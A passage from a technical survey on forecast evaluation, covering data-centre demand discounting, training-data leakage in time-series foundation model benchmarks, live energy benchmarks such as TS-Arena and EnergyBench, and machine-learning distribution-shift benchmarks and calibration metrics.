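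The argument for discounting is that, without it, other customers may have to pay for power plants and lines that nobody uses. Physical limits are another reason to discount. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA sees growth held back by slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. It also reports that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can support.

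The main argument against discounting requests is that nobody knows the right discount. Suppose requests total 100 GW. If each project appears in two to five queues, 50–90% of projects go ahead, and each uses 50–80% of its request, real demand is between 5 and 36 GW. A discount taken from past data is also a bias correction, and correcting for past bias made most of EIA's projections worse. ERCOT's factor of one half comes from data centres that may still have been adding servers, and AI facilities may run closer to full capacity than older ones did.

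A discount that is right for the country can also be useless to a single utility. If a 300 MW project has a 25% chance of coming to its area, the expected demand is 75 MW, but the real demand will be 300 MW or nothing. The utility needs a plan for both outcomes, and its best planning figure depends on how harmful a shortage is relative to a surplus. If a shortage does four times as much harm per megawatt, the pinball score implies planning for the 80% quantile of demand, which here is the full 300 MW.

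Charging developers for reserved capacity, as in Ohio, reduces the need to guess. A 2025 Texas law requires large customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, though duplicates in other states remain hidden. Utilities could also publish a probability for each request and record each year which projects connected and how much power they drew. That would provide hundreds of outcomes well before 2030, but they would be far from independent, because a fall in AI investment or a chip shortage would delay projects everywhere at once.

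## Live benchmarks of day-ahead energy forecasts

Day-ahead forecasts can be checked much sooner than long-range projections, so a benchmark can collect them live all year. The 2024 competition collected them live for 90 days. Most benchmarks still use fixed sets of past data, which work poorly for evaluating time-series foundation models because the huge datasets used to train these models may include the test data.

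### Test data in the training collection

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 published models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets it found, or about 24, had never been part of any model's training data. For instance, the training data for Lag-Llama and Timer included a dataset of Australian electricity demand that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used to test forecasts of unfamiliar series. Overlaps are hard to spot because datasets circulate under several names and in altered forms. One dataset in a popular collection is a rescaled part of the Australian data.

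Meyer and colleagues also summarise an experiment by the makers of GIFT-Eval, a fixed benchmark. It compared two versions of the model Moirai, an earlier one whose training data overlapped slightly with the test set and a new one trained without any test data. The earlier version's mean percentage error was lower by an average of 8 points at short horizons and 29 points at long ones. These averages are doubtful, because the table behind them lists identical results for two different datasets in six places. The results for five-minute traffic data from Seattle, which don't have this problem, show that the largest model's error at medium horizons was 33% with the overlap and 85% without it, while the smallest model's was 75% and 77%. On a set of taxi data, the overlap did not help at medium horizons. The two versions' training data also differed in other ways, so the overlap may not explain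 the whole gap.

In another benchmark, the organisers accidentally tested several models on three datasets from those models' training data. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the best foundation model's advantage was 0.3–14% on the uncontaminated datasets and much larger on these three, where they report its error as "47% - 184% lower". That range cannot be literally right, because an error cannot fall by more than 100%.

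### Leakage through correlated series

Information about a test can leak into the training data even if the data include none of the test series. A city's bus and metro passenger numbers rise and fall together, so training on one month's bus counts gives a model information about that month's metro counts. Similarly, a region's weather records contain information about its solar output that no forecaster had in advance.

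Meyer and colleagues report a test of this by Joaquín Amat Rodrigo and Javier Escobar Ortiz, who forecast metro use in Madrid with models trained only on other kinds of transport. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training data stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when the data continued through it. This reduction is close to the largest effect one could expect, since nearly all the training series were strongly correlated with the target.

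Meyer's team then tried a more diluted case, training a small model on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and testing it on the American S&P 500 index during the 2020 crash. Extending the training data for those seven indices through 2020 cut the average error by 12% for the period up to 1 May, with an improvement in eight of ten training runs. It made no difference after that date. All ten runs concern the same crash, so they are weak evidence about other events, and the team stresses that the size of indirect leakage in real foundation models is largely unknown.

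Indirect leakage is a particular problem for tests of distribution shift, because a pandemic or a fuel crisis affects thousands of series at once. A model trained on data up to 2024 has learned from many series that include the lockdowns and the gas crisis, so testing it on French load in March 2020 would not show how well it forecasts during an unfamiliar shock, even if its training data never included French load. Meyer and colleagues therefore propose testing only on observations later than the training data of every model in the comparison.

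### Fourteen clean days

Following that rule leaves very little data for testing new models. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) compared three foundation models with two conventional ones at forecasting carbon intensity (emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity) in nine Nordic price zones. On 361 forecast days in 2025, which may overlap with training data, the foundation models' mean percentage errors were 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points lower than the conventional models'. On the 14 available days after the newest model's release, they were 0.73 to 1.33 points lower.

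Nicolaysen had calculated beforehand that 14 days of data could reliably reveal only differences of about 3 points or more, so he reported all six comparisons as "not determined". The similar results suggest that leakage did not create most of the advantage in 2025. But in the least precise comparison, leakage could have contributed as much as about 0.7 points, more than half the advantage, without triggering a warning.

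Nicolaysen preregistered the analysis, fixing and timestamping the design and code before any foundation model made a forecast. This prevents a researcher from choosing a favourable comparison afterwards, but it does not prevent leakage, because the forecasts were made after the outcomes had occurred. To prevent leakage, forecasters have to preregister the forecasts as well.

### Information from after the deadline

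In energy backtests, which simulate forecasts on past data, archives also make it easy to include information that appeared after the forecast was due. This fault affects ordinary models too. Bids for the European day-ahead auction close at noon, but *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) points out that several price-forecasting studies used grid operators' wind and solar forecasts that appear only around 18:00.

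The problem is less obvious with weather forecasts, because archives label each run by its starting time. The American GFS model starts a run at 06:00 UTC, which is 08:00 summer time in Brussels. Genov and colleagues allow seven hours for its publication, so they treat it as usable from 15:00, three hours after the auction closes. A researcher who simulates a forecast made at 11:30 and picks the latest run by its label would use this one by mistake.

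On the same cases, the best models limited to information from before the deadline had 21% more error on wind and 17% more on solar than the forecasts that grid operators published after it. Some of this gap may come from the operators' methods rather than their later data, so it is only a rough guide to how much a backtest that uses later information could overstate a model's accuracy.

### Locking forecasts before the outcomes exist

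Meyer's group built a platform for preregistered forecasts, described in *TS-Arena* (2026). It covers 186 series of load, generation and prices from Germany, Finland and the United States, and runs in repeated rounds:

1. The platform opens a round for a group of similar series at a published time.
2. It sends participants the latest 1,000 values of each series.
3. Participants upload forecasts for the next day at 15-minute intervals, or for the next three days at hourly intervals.
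4. The platform closes submissions before it records the next value and rejects late entries. For 15-minute data, participants have 14 minutes.
5. Once the outcomes are known, it divides each model's mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast.
6. It compares every pair of models in the round, counts the lower error as a win, and updates both ratings.

Neither kind of leakage is possible, because nobody can train a model on values that do not exist yet. The platform also archives the data as they stood at each moment, which preserves what a model received even if the data are later corrected. But it supplies no weather forecasts. Its rounds also start from the last published value instead of a market deadline, so a trader could not have used these forecasts as bids.

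### TS-Arena's results for 2025

The platform's first year of results, for 2025, comes from a backtest, so the forecasts were not locked in advance. Each foundation model was included only from its release date onward, which rules out leakage. The backtest covered more than 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million outcomes.

| Model | Rounds | Rating | Error relative to naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1289 | 0.73 |
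| TiRex | 3,319 | 1270 | 0.68 |
| Moirai 2 (small) | 1,150 | 1263 | 0.77 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1,902 | 1240 | 0.75 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 5,090 | 1214 | 0.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.98 |

Most of the foundation models clearly beat the seasonal naive forecast, a form of persistence, but the order among the leaders is uncertain. TiRex has a lower error than Chronos-2 but also a lower rating. *TS-Arena* suggests that TiRex is more consistent, while larger models win more often but sometimes make large errors. TiRex entered at the end of May and Chronos-2 in mid-October, so their errors cover different periods, and part of the difference may reflect the season.

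The platform's ratings depend on the order of the games, so it computes the intervals around them by replaying all the rounds in 500 random orders. These intervals measure the effect of the order, but not how the results would vary with different days. The intervals for Chronos-Bolt after 5,090 rounds and Moirai 2 after 1,150 are both about 180 points wide, although according to the paper, models with a long record get narrower intervals.

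Results also varied by type of series. For German data at 15-minute intervals, the lowest relative error was 0.23 for load, 0.71 for prices and 0.85 for generation. The team left out coal and gas generation because these plants often stand idle for long periods and then start up when weather and demand require it, and past output alone is not enough to predict these starts.

### One frozen set of inputs

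EnergyBench, which Genov and colleagues started in October 2026, supplies the missing weather data. It covers prices, wind, solar output and load in six price zones: Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany with Luxembourg, and the two halves of Denmark. At 11:30 each day, the system freezes and publishes one set of inputs. These include the last 28 days of each series, forecasts from three weather models at 153 points, grid operators' load forecasts and fuel costs. The organisers run every model themselves on these inputs, and runs that finish after noon do not count.

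This isolates the model better than the 2024 competition did, and outsiders can reproduce any forecast from the archived inputs. As a tradeoff, EnergyBench excludes forecasters who rely on private data or will not share their code.

The reference forecast repeats the value from the same quarter-hour a week earlier. For each series, the organisers add up a model's absolute errors over all days and divide by the reference's total. Averaging daily ratios would give too much weight to days when the reference was right by luck. Suppose a model errs by 10 MW on each of two days, while the reference errs by 1 MW and 99 MW. The average of the daily ratios is about 5, but the ratio of the totals is 0.2.

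### The value of weather inputs

Ten foundation models ran twice each day, once with only the series' history and once with the additional inputs. Over the first 32 days, the additional inputs cut the models' errors by 37–51%. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Relative error, history only | Relative error, all inputs | Change for wind | Change for solar | Change for prices | Change for load |
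|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 0.58 | 0.28 | −73% | −61% | −33% | −1% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −67% | −57% | −34% | −4% |
| Timestral | 0.51 | 0.27 | −72% | −53% | −21% | −3% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.36 | −65% | −48% | −15% | +31% |

On 8 October, for example, Belgian wind farms generated more than 3 gigawatts (GW) until midday. Using only past output, Chronos-2 forecast less than 0.3 GW throughout the day. With weather inputs, its forecast followed the actual output more closely, although it showed the evening decline too late. Every model with these inputs had a lower error than every model without them, regardless of model size.

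The added inputs hardly improved load forecasts, because recent load history already contains the daily and weekly cycles. TimesFM 2.5's load forecasts got worse. It receives the inputs through a simple regression fitted to 28 days of data, which extrapolates poorly. A LightGBM model trained on the same 28 days had a slightly higher load error than the weekly reference, while one trained on two years had an error about a third lower than the reference. October weather is also an undemanding test. During a severe cold spell, a model without temperature forecasts could miss a large rise in demand.

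### Grid operators' forecasts

Genov and colleagues also compared the models with the forecasts that grid operators publish before the auction. These forecasts are available for wind and solar in Belgium and the Netherlands, and for load in four zones. The table shows how much larger each model's error was than the operators' over 18 days, with 95% intervals for the overall figure.

| Model | All eight series | Wind and solar | Load |
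|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral | 11% (0 to 23%) | 16% | 6% |
| t0-gamma | 13% (1 to 26%) | 22% | 4% |
| Chronos-2 | 20% (6 to 35%) | 32% | 8% |
| LightGBM, two years of data | 11% (2 to 20%) | 1% | 22% |

The operators forecast wind and solar more accurately than every foundation model, but a LightGBM model trained on these series roughly matched the operators. Forecasting a series without training on it is convenient, but for wind and solar it still meant losing some accuracy. On load, the average gap was small, but results differed greatly between countries. Timestral and t0-gamma did slightly better than the operators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, but had 41–59% more error in France.

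Combining models helped, as it had in the lockdown contest. The median of the forecasts from five foundation models and LightGBM had the highest rating in the benchmark. Its error was 5% higher than that of the operators' forecasts, but with only 14 days of forecasts, the uncertainty interval for that difference runs from 6% lower to 18% higher.

### What ratings leave out

EnergyBench ranks its entries with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entry i a strength pᵢ and assumes that

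chance that i beats j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

rating of i = 1000 + 400 log₁₀ pᵢ

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of games, and a lead of 400 points means winning 91%. The organisers fit all games at once, so the order of the games does not matter. They compute intervals with a bootstrap over whole days, like the one in the 2021 load contest, so the intervals reflect how much the ranking depends on which days occurred.

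A rating reflects how often a model beats its competitors but not by how much. Suppose one model errs by 100 MW on each of 32 days, while another errs by 98 MW on the first 31 days and by 2,000 MW on the last. If only these two compete, the second model leads by about 600 rating points, although its average error is 57% larger. A model that fails badly in rare conditions can keep a high rating, so ratings are a poor measure of reliability under shift. In the real results, the LightGBM model trained on two years of data beat the grid operators in only 44% of wind and solar comparisons, yet its total error was about the same as theirs. Genov and colleagues report pooled errors next to the ratings for this reason.

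A live benchmark also needs a rule for missing forecasts. EnergyBench leaves a failed run out of that day's games, which is fair only because the organisers run the models. If participants submitted their own forecasts, they could improve their ratings by skipping difficult days.

### A month of autumn

The first results cover 2 October to 2 November 2026, and some series have only 16 scored days. That period includes neither summer solar peaks nor winter demand peaks, so the results provide little evidence of how the models would handle a large shift.

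Models that join later are scored on different days, which can reverse a comparison of their errors. Without weather inputs, the largest version of Toto 2 had a relative error of 0.465 over its nine days, while Timestral had 0.511 over its 18 days but 0.443 on the nine they shared. Ratings reduce the problem by linking models through common opponents, but they assume that relative strengths stay the same. A rating based on different weeks can still mislead if one model is better in calm weather and another in storms.

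Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, found that rankings can differ greatly between fixed and live tests. In a one-month live test on ten datasets from several fields, Chronos-2, which leads three fixed benchmarks, ranked near the bottom of the foundation models on CRPS. They attribute this mainly to drift in the data, but the evidence is thin, since Chronos-2 still came second on root-mean-square error and at times ranked first in the team's own weekly CRPS rankings.

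The recorded outcomes can also change. Genov and colleagues score wind, solar and load forecasts against the first complete data, check for revisions until three days after delivery, and rescore the day if its total energy changes by more than 0.5%. They found much larger problems in the European database they first used, which covered only about 1% of Dutch solar panels and showed a midday load of about 6 GW when the national total was 17 GW, a gap much like the one between metered and actual demand in Alberta. They switched to a national source and discarded the earlier Dutch forecasts for these targets.

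Live testing also exposed data faults that a cleaned archive would hide. On six of the 32 days, one of the three weather forecasts arrived incomplete. Models that used that forecast as a separate input lost accuracy, while those that used the average of all three were barely affected.

Researchers can still choose which results to emphasise after the forecasts are locked. EnergyBench's organisers acknowledge that they chose their comparisons after seeing the record. Nicolaysen fixed the analysis in advance, but not the forecasts. Fixing both in advance would make a stronger test, and Nicolaysen has started logging forecasts daily to analyse later with the same code.

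### The case for fixed benchmarks

In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) defend fixed test sets as a tool for developing models. Their benchmark has 100 forecasting tasks from public datasets, 46 of them with additional inputs such as weather or prices. Anyone who submits a pretrained model must report which tasks overlap with its training data. The organisers then replace the model's results on those tasks with the scores of an older model, Chronos-Bolt.

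Dropping the affected tasks for one model would mean comparing models on different tasks, and dropping them for everyone would shrink the benchmark with each new submission. Substituting Chronos-Bolt's results avoids both problems, but the score of a model with many overlaps then depends partly on Chronos-Bolt's performance. For Moirai 2.0, 28% of the task results are substituted. When the team removed Moirai 2.0 and the ten tasks that overlapped with any other model's training data, the ranking of the remaining models did not change.

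This procedure depends on honest and complete reporting, and it does not address indirect leakage. It also permits training on the same data at a different frequency, such as daily totals of an hourly test series. Meyer and colleagues argue that this is leakage too, because both versions contain the same trends and seasonal patterns.

Shchur and colleagues accept that only hidden or future data can eliminate leakage, but argue that neither is well suited to model development. Organisers of a hidden test have to limit submissions and cannot show developers which series their model got wrong, and a live test can take months to produce results. Shchur and colleagues regard live and fixed benchmarks as complementary.

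Their point about delay applies even to day-ahead forecasts, where each outcome arrives quickly. After 18 days, the interval for the gap between Timestral and the grid operators was still 23 points wide. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many days, or about ten weeks, which is too long for a developer who wants to compare dozens of settings.

As a compromise, TS-Arena publishes an archive of its past rounds every quarter. Developers can test a new model on these rounds immediately if all its training data predate them. This again relies on developers to report their training data accurately, and each archive stops being a clean test once new models train on data from the same months.

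## How machine-learning benchmarks measure reliability under shift

Live energy benchmarks score forecasts after each day's outcome is known, but most machine-learning benchmarks use fixed data with two test sets. The in-distribution set comes from the same conditions as the training data, and the shifted set comes from different ones. Researchers usually measure a model's robustness by how much worse it does on the shifted set.

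### Weather forecasts for unfamiliar climates

The *Shifts* benchmark (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) includes a weather task, so it allows a direct comparison with forecasting practice. It also covers machine translation and the movement of vehicles around a self-driving car. Most of its data comes from the technology company Yandex.

In the weather task, a model predicts the temperature, or one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation, at about 8,000 weather stations. Most of its 123 inputs come from three physical weather models, so the task is to correct their forecasts. The data run from September 2018 to September 2019, and the benchmark divides them by date and climate.

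| Data | Dates | Climate types | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | September 2018 to 8 April 2019 | Tropical, dry, mild temperate | 3.13 million |
| In-distribution test | Same as training | Same as training | 0.56 million |
| Shifted development | 8 July to 1 September 2019 | Snow | 0.05 million |
| Shifted test | 14 May to 8 July 2019 | Snow, polar | 0.58 million |

Because the data cover only one year, the later dates test a change of season rather than a change in the climate. A working forecaster would have data from earlier summers. The shifted development set, which developers can use to tune their models, also comes from after the test period.

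An ensemble of ten boosted-tree models had a root-mean-square temperature error of 1.52 °C on the in-distribution test and 2.37 °C on the shifted one. Its accuracy in classifying cloud and precipitation fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. Always predicting the majority class would have been right 37.9% of the time on the first test and 30.0% on the second, so the ensemble's skill relative to that baseline fell from 49% to 24%. The temperature results have no baseline, although the inputs include the climatological temperature and the raw forecast of the American GFS model, either of which could have served as one.

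The higher error could mean that the model lacked suitable training data or that the weather in the shifted set was harder to forecast. Malinin and colleagues provide evidence on this by retraining the ensemble with more data.

| Training data | Temperature error, shifted test | Accuracy on classes, shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.37 °C | 46.7% |
| Other climates added | 2.26 °C | 50.4% |
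| Later dates added | 2.16 °C | 50.2% |
| Both added | 2.04 °C | 53.0% |

The added data removed 0.33 °C of the 0.85 °C gap between the two test sets, or about 40%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from weather that is harder to predict. But the added data appear to cover new climates only in the old months and the new months only in old climates, so some of the remaining gap may still be due to shift.

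### Handing off the least certain predictions

Larger errors do less harm if a model's uncertainty estimates identify them. Malinin and colleagues use an error-retention curve to test whether they do. The evaluator replaces predictions with the true answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and recomputes the mean error over all cases after each replacement until no predictions remain. A smaller area under the curve is better.

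Suppose four predictions have squared errors of 9, 4, 2 and 1, with a mean of 4. If the model is most uncertain about the predictions with the largest errors, replacing them with the true values one at a time, most uncertain first, lowers the mean to 1.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the area under the error curve is 1.19. In the reverse order, the area is 2.81. Replacing predictions at random gives an average area of 2, half the initial mean error.

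This allows a comparison of the weather results with random replacement. Single models had an average area of 2.32 on the two test sets combined. Their root-mean-square error was 2.16 °C, so random replacement would have given 2.16²/2 = 2.33, which means their uncertainty estimates were almost useless for this purpose. The ensemble's area was 1.34, a third below the 2.00 expected from random replacement, although its root-mean-square error was only 7% lower than the single models'.

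Part of the ensemble's advantage may come from pooling the two test sets. An uncertainty estimate that only identified which set each case came from would reduce the ensemble's area from 2.00 to about 1.58, without separating good predictions from bad ones within either set. Plotting a separate curve for each set would remove this effect.

The area also shrinks when predictions improve, even if the uncertainty estimates do not. Malinin and colleagues therefore add a curve that measures how well low uncertainty identifies acceptable temperature predictions, defined as those within 1 °C of the true value.

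Detecting shift is a different task from detecting errors. For a randomly chosen pair of weather cases, one shifted and one in-distribution, a measure of disagreement among the ensemble's members is higher for the shifted case 80% of the time. The ensemble's total variance, which also includes each member's own uncertainty estimate, is higher for the shifted case only 66% of the time, but it is slightly better at identifying errors. In the vehicle task, uncertainty barely beat chance at detecting shift, at 51–53%, even though one ensemble's position error rose by 26% when the test moved from dry weather in Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) still uses these vehicle data to test a new method for detecting shift.

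Retention curves assume that someone can supply the right answer on request. A human translator can often do this for an uncertain translation, but nobody can do it for tomorrow's temperature, so a weather forecaster has to express the uncertainty in the forecast itself. The CRPS scores that directly.

### Expected calibration error

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured calibration as test data moved steadily away from training data. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. They also tested models on text and online advert clicks.

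One of their measures was the expected calibration error (ECE), which is popular in machine learning. The evaluator groups predictions into bins by confidence, the probability that the model gives to its chosen class. With nₛ of the N cases in bin s,

ECE = Σ (nₛ/N) × |accuracy in bin s − mean confidence in bin s|

A constant forecast at the base rate has an ECE of zero. In the rain example from the first section, it rained on 26 days in 100. A forecaster who always gives a 26% chance of rain is 74% confident of a dry day, and is right on 74% of days. The more useful forecaster, who gave 10% on some days and 60% on others, has an ECE of 0.04 because the 60% forecasts were too high. The constant forecaster therefore has the better ECE, although the more useful forecaster does better on the Brier score, a proper score, with 0.158 against 0.192.

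The ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose a model is 60% confident in half its predictions and 80% confident in the rest, but is right 70% of the time in both groups. With one bin the errors cancel and the ECE is zero, while with two bins it is 0.1. Small bins can instead make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model is about 80% confident in every case, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is about 3 percentage points with 100 cases in each bin and 10 points with ten.

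The image results show that this is a practical problem. The table gives median scores over all 80 corrupted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors for all classes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.754 |
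| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Dropout averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. Its ECE is less than half the single network's, but its Brier score is worse. Reporting only the ECE would have made dropout look like a clear improvement.

The logarithmic score, −log p for the probability p given to the actual outcome, is also proper, but it rises much more steeply than the Brier score as p approaches zero. Lowering the probability of an event that then happens from 1% to 0.01% raises the binary Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.9998, while the logarithmic score doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful if confident mistakes about rare events are especially harmful, though a few such mistakes can dominate the average score.

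Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, for every method. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by an amount fitted to held-out data, worked well on unshifted data. In the advertising test, however, it did worse than no correction, with a median expected calibration error of 0.113 compared with 0.097. Ensembles did best on most measures.

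Corrupting a photograph does not change its label, so the uncertainty term in the Brier decomposition stays constant. But blur removes information, so even an ideal classifier would make more mistakes. The loss of resolution may therefore be partly unavoidable, while miscalibration can in principle be corrected.

### Datasets chosen because models do worse

Two later benchmarks replaced artificial corruption with changes that occur in practice. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets. Some test a model on groups missing from its training data, such as tumour images from a new hospital. Others measure its worst result across groups included in that data. In one example, a model identified land use correctly in 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. Standard training did substantially worse on the shifted data in all ten datasets,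 and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap.

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) studied gradual change by training models on earlier years and testing them on later ones, using five datasets and six tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for hospital deaths, where it gives the percentage of pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly. The last column is for models trained on the earlier years in chronological order, which gives the most recent of those years more influence.

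| Task | Earlier years, standard training | Later years, standard training | Later years, training in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Hospital deaths | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Field of research papers | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 |

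Yao and colleagues report an average performance drop of 20%, but these figures give an average drop for standard training of 11.5 points, or 15% of the original score. None of the 13 methods they tested was consistently better than standard training. Favouring recent data improved results for research papers but worsened them for satellite images and hospital deaths. Price forecasters face the same trade-off when they choose a training window.

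Both teams included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. This is reasonable for developing better methods, but it makes the average drop a poor measure of how often shift causes harm. Koh and colleagues list five other datasets in which shift caused no appreciable drop, including Amazon and Yelp reviews from different periods. Choosing datasets by their results is like choosing days by their outcome, as the record-heat study did.

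### Comparison with forecasting practice

The table compares three of these benchmarks with the practices described in earlier sections.

| | Corrupted images | Shifts weather task | Wild-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reference for the new data | No | Only for cloud and precipitation | No |
| Harder cases separated from model decay | Partly, because labels stay fixed | Partly, by retraining | Partly, by retraining |
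| Updating allowed | No | No | In one of two tests |
| Tests in time order | No | Partly | Yes |
| Uncertainty reported | Across corruptions | Across training runs | Across training runs |

WILDS splits most of its datasets by hospital, camera, user or another grouping rather than by date.

Wild-Time comes closest to forecasting practice because, besides the fixed split, it has a test in which researchers update the model at each period and score it on the next few, much like the rolling tests in load forecasting. Yao and colleagues also trained models on both earlier and later years, and concluded that shift, rather than harder examples, explains the drop in performance. But difficulty can also vary between years. Models did better on yearbooks from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although the later yearbooks were further from the training data.

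To help separate these effects, an evaluator could use the most common topic's share of headlines in each test year as a simple reference. If that share fell from 30% to 20%, part of the model's lower accuracy would come from a more varied mix of topics.

Repeated training runs measure how much the results depend on the random start of training, but not how much they depend on which cases happened to be in the test. The shifted weather test has more than half a million rows but covers only eight weeks, and neighbouring stations have the same weather. Resampling whole days or weeks, as in the load competition, would better estimate how much the results might differ in another summer.

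### Reading a table of shifted errors

*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) describes a method that keeps a trained forecaster fixed and uses new outcomes to update a small correction to its output. One test trains a model on hourly readings from an electrical transformer and applies it to a transformer at another location. A second trains a model on flu data from before COVID-19 and applies it to the pandemic period. The table gives mean absolute errors for forecasts covering the next 24 hours for the transformer test and the next 24 weeks for the flu test.

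| Forecaster | First transformer | Second transformer | Flu before COVID-19 | Flu during COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN, a convolutional network | 0.46 | 2.51 | 1.67 | 4.54 |
| TCN with updating | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| GPT4TS | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.32 |
| GPT4TS with updating | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.09 |

Without updating, TCN's error is 5.5 times as large on the second transformer as on the first. GPT4TS forecast the same readings with an error of 0.55, so harder data can explain little of TCN's increase. The cause of GPT4TS's own increase, from 0.38 to 0.55, is less clear. A naive forecast for both transformers would help show whether the second is harder to predict, but the results do not include one.

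TCN's 80% prediction intervals contained 66% of outcomes for the first transformer and 7% for the second, although their average width was the same. Accuracy and calibration both failed on the second transformer, and the width of the intervals did not reflect either failure.

Updating also helped where there was supposedly no shift, cutting TCN's error in forecasting pre-pandemic flu by 58%. Much of this improvement may come from how soon the method receives outcomes. In the main tests, it receives the outcome of each forecast one step after issuing it. The forecasts start one step apart, so for a 24-hour forecast the method appears to see all 24 hours of readings after only one hour. Huang and colleagues also tested longer delays.

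| Outcomes arrive after | Second transformer, TCN, 96 hours ahead | Flu during COVID-19, GPT4TS, 48 weeks ahead | New York weather, Autoformer, 96 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 2.56 | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| One step | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Half the forecast period | 0.89 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
| The full forecast period | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| Twice the forecast period | 1.86 | 2.07 | 1.62 |

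A forecaster has to wait until the full forecast period ends to see the complete outcome. With that delay, updating the model still helped greatly on the transformer data, but it made the flu and New York forecasts worse than not updating. A method that used partial outcomes, which arrive earlier, might do better. Even so, the main results overstate what this method could achieve in operation.

The size of the original gap also depends on how long the model was trained. TCN's error during the pandemic was 3.19 after five passes through the training data and 4.54 after 100. Huang and colleagues chose 100 by comparing results on the test sets, including the shifted ones. A forecaster would not have had those results when training the model.

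The error tables don't include sampling uncertainty. For flu, the 108 test forecasts each span 24 weeks and start one week apart, so together they cover 131 weeks, or fewer than six separate 24-week periods.

Huang and colleagues call GPT4TS a forecaster based on a large language model, but it uses only two layers of GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. Its results do not involve text, and they are not evidence of how current language models perform when conditions change over time.

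### Late, costly and disputed labels

Power and weather forecasters usually learn the outcome within days, with little extra effort. In many machine-learning applications, the outcome, or label, arrives later or requires expert work. In the Wild-Time readmission task, a hospital has to wait 15 days to learn whether a patient returned. To protect privacy, the published records also give admission dates only to within three years, so researchers cannot use them to track a model month by month. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added the task of outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, and someone has to mark the lesions before an evaluator can score the model.

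The time it takes to label cases limits how quickly an evaluator can detect a problem. Detecting a fall in a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 75% takes about 420 labelled cases, if the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the drop. If an expert needs ten minutes for each case, that is 70 hours of work. A load forecaster gets 420 hourly outcomes in 18 days, although they are not independent.

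People may also disagree about the right label. The Shifts translation task scores English-to-Russian translations by their overlap with a reference translation. An ensemble scored 30.1 on news and 21.5 on Reddit comments, but slang can have many acceptable translations, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. Weather datasets also differ, as the record-heat studies showed, but a thermometer reading is a clearer standard than a single translation.

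Predictions can also change the outcome. If a hospital gives extra care to patients whom a model rates as likely to return, fewer of them will return, and the model will appear to overestimate the risk. A weather forecast does not affect the weather, but an electricity forecast can affect demand, because customers may use less power when they are warned of a shortage.

Weather forecasters also have physical models, which provide an independent comparison and can simulate conditions that have not yet occurred. Researchers used such a simulation to test AI weather models on the climate of 2049. No comparable models exist for how slang or hospital practice will change. Electricity demand and prices also depend on human behaviour, so this advantage applies mainly to the weather part of an energy forecast.

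When labels are late, an operator can still monitor a model's inputs, but these may not change in a concept shift, where the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Huang and colleagues combine changes in their model's disagreement on recent inputs with its error on old labelled data to produce a warning signal. The signal's correlation with the actual error was 0.59 for the transformer data, 0.51 for flu and 0.24 for weather. They acknowledge that inputs alone cannot reveal a concept shift. An operator who suspects one therefore needs labels for at least a random sample of recent cases, because labelling only the cases with high uncertainty would miss confident mistakes.
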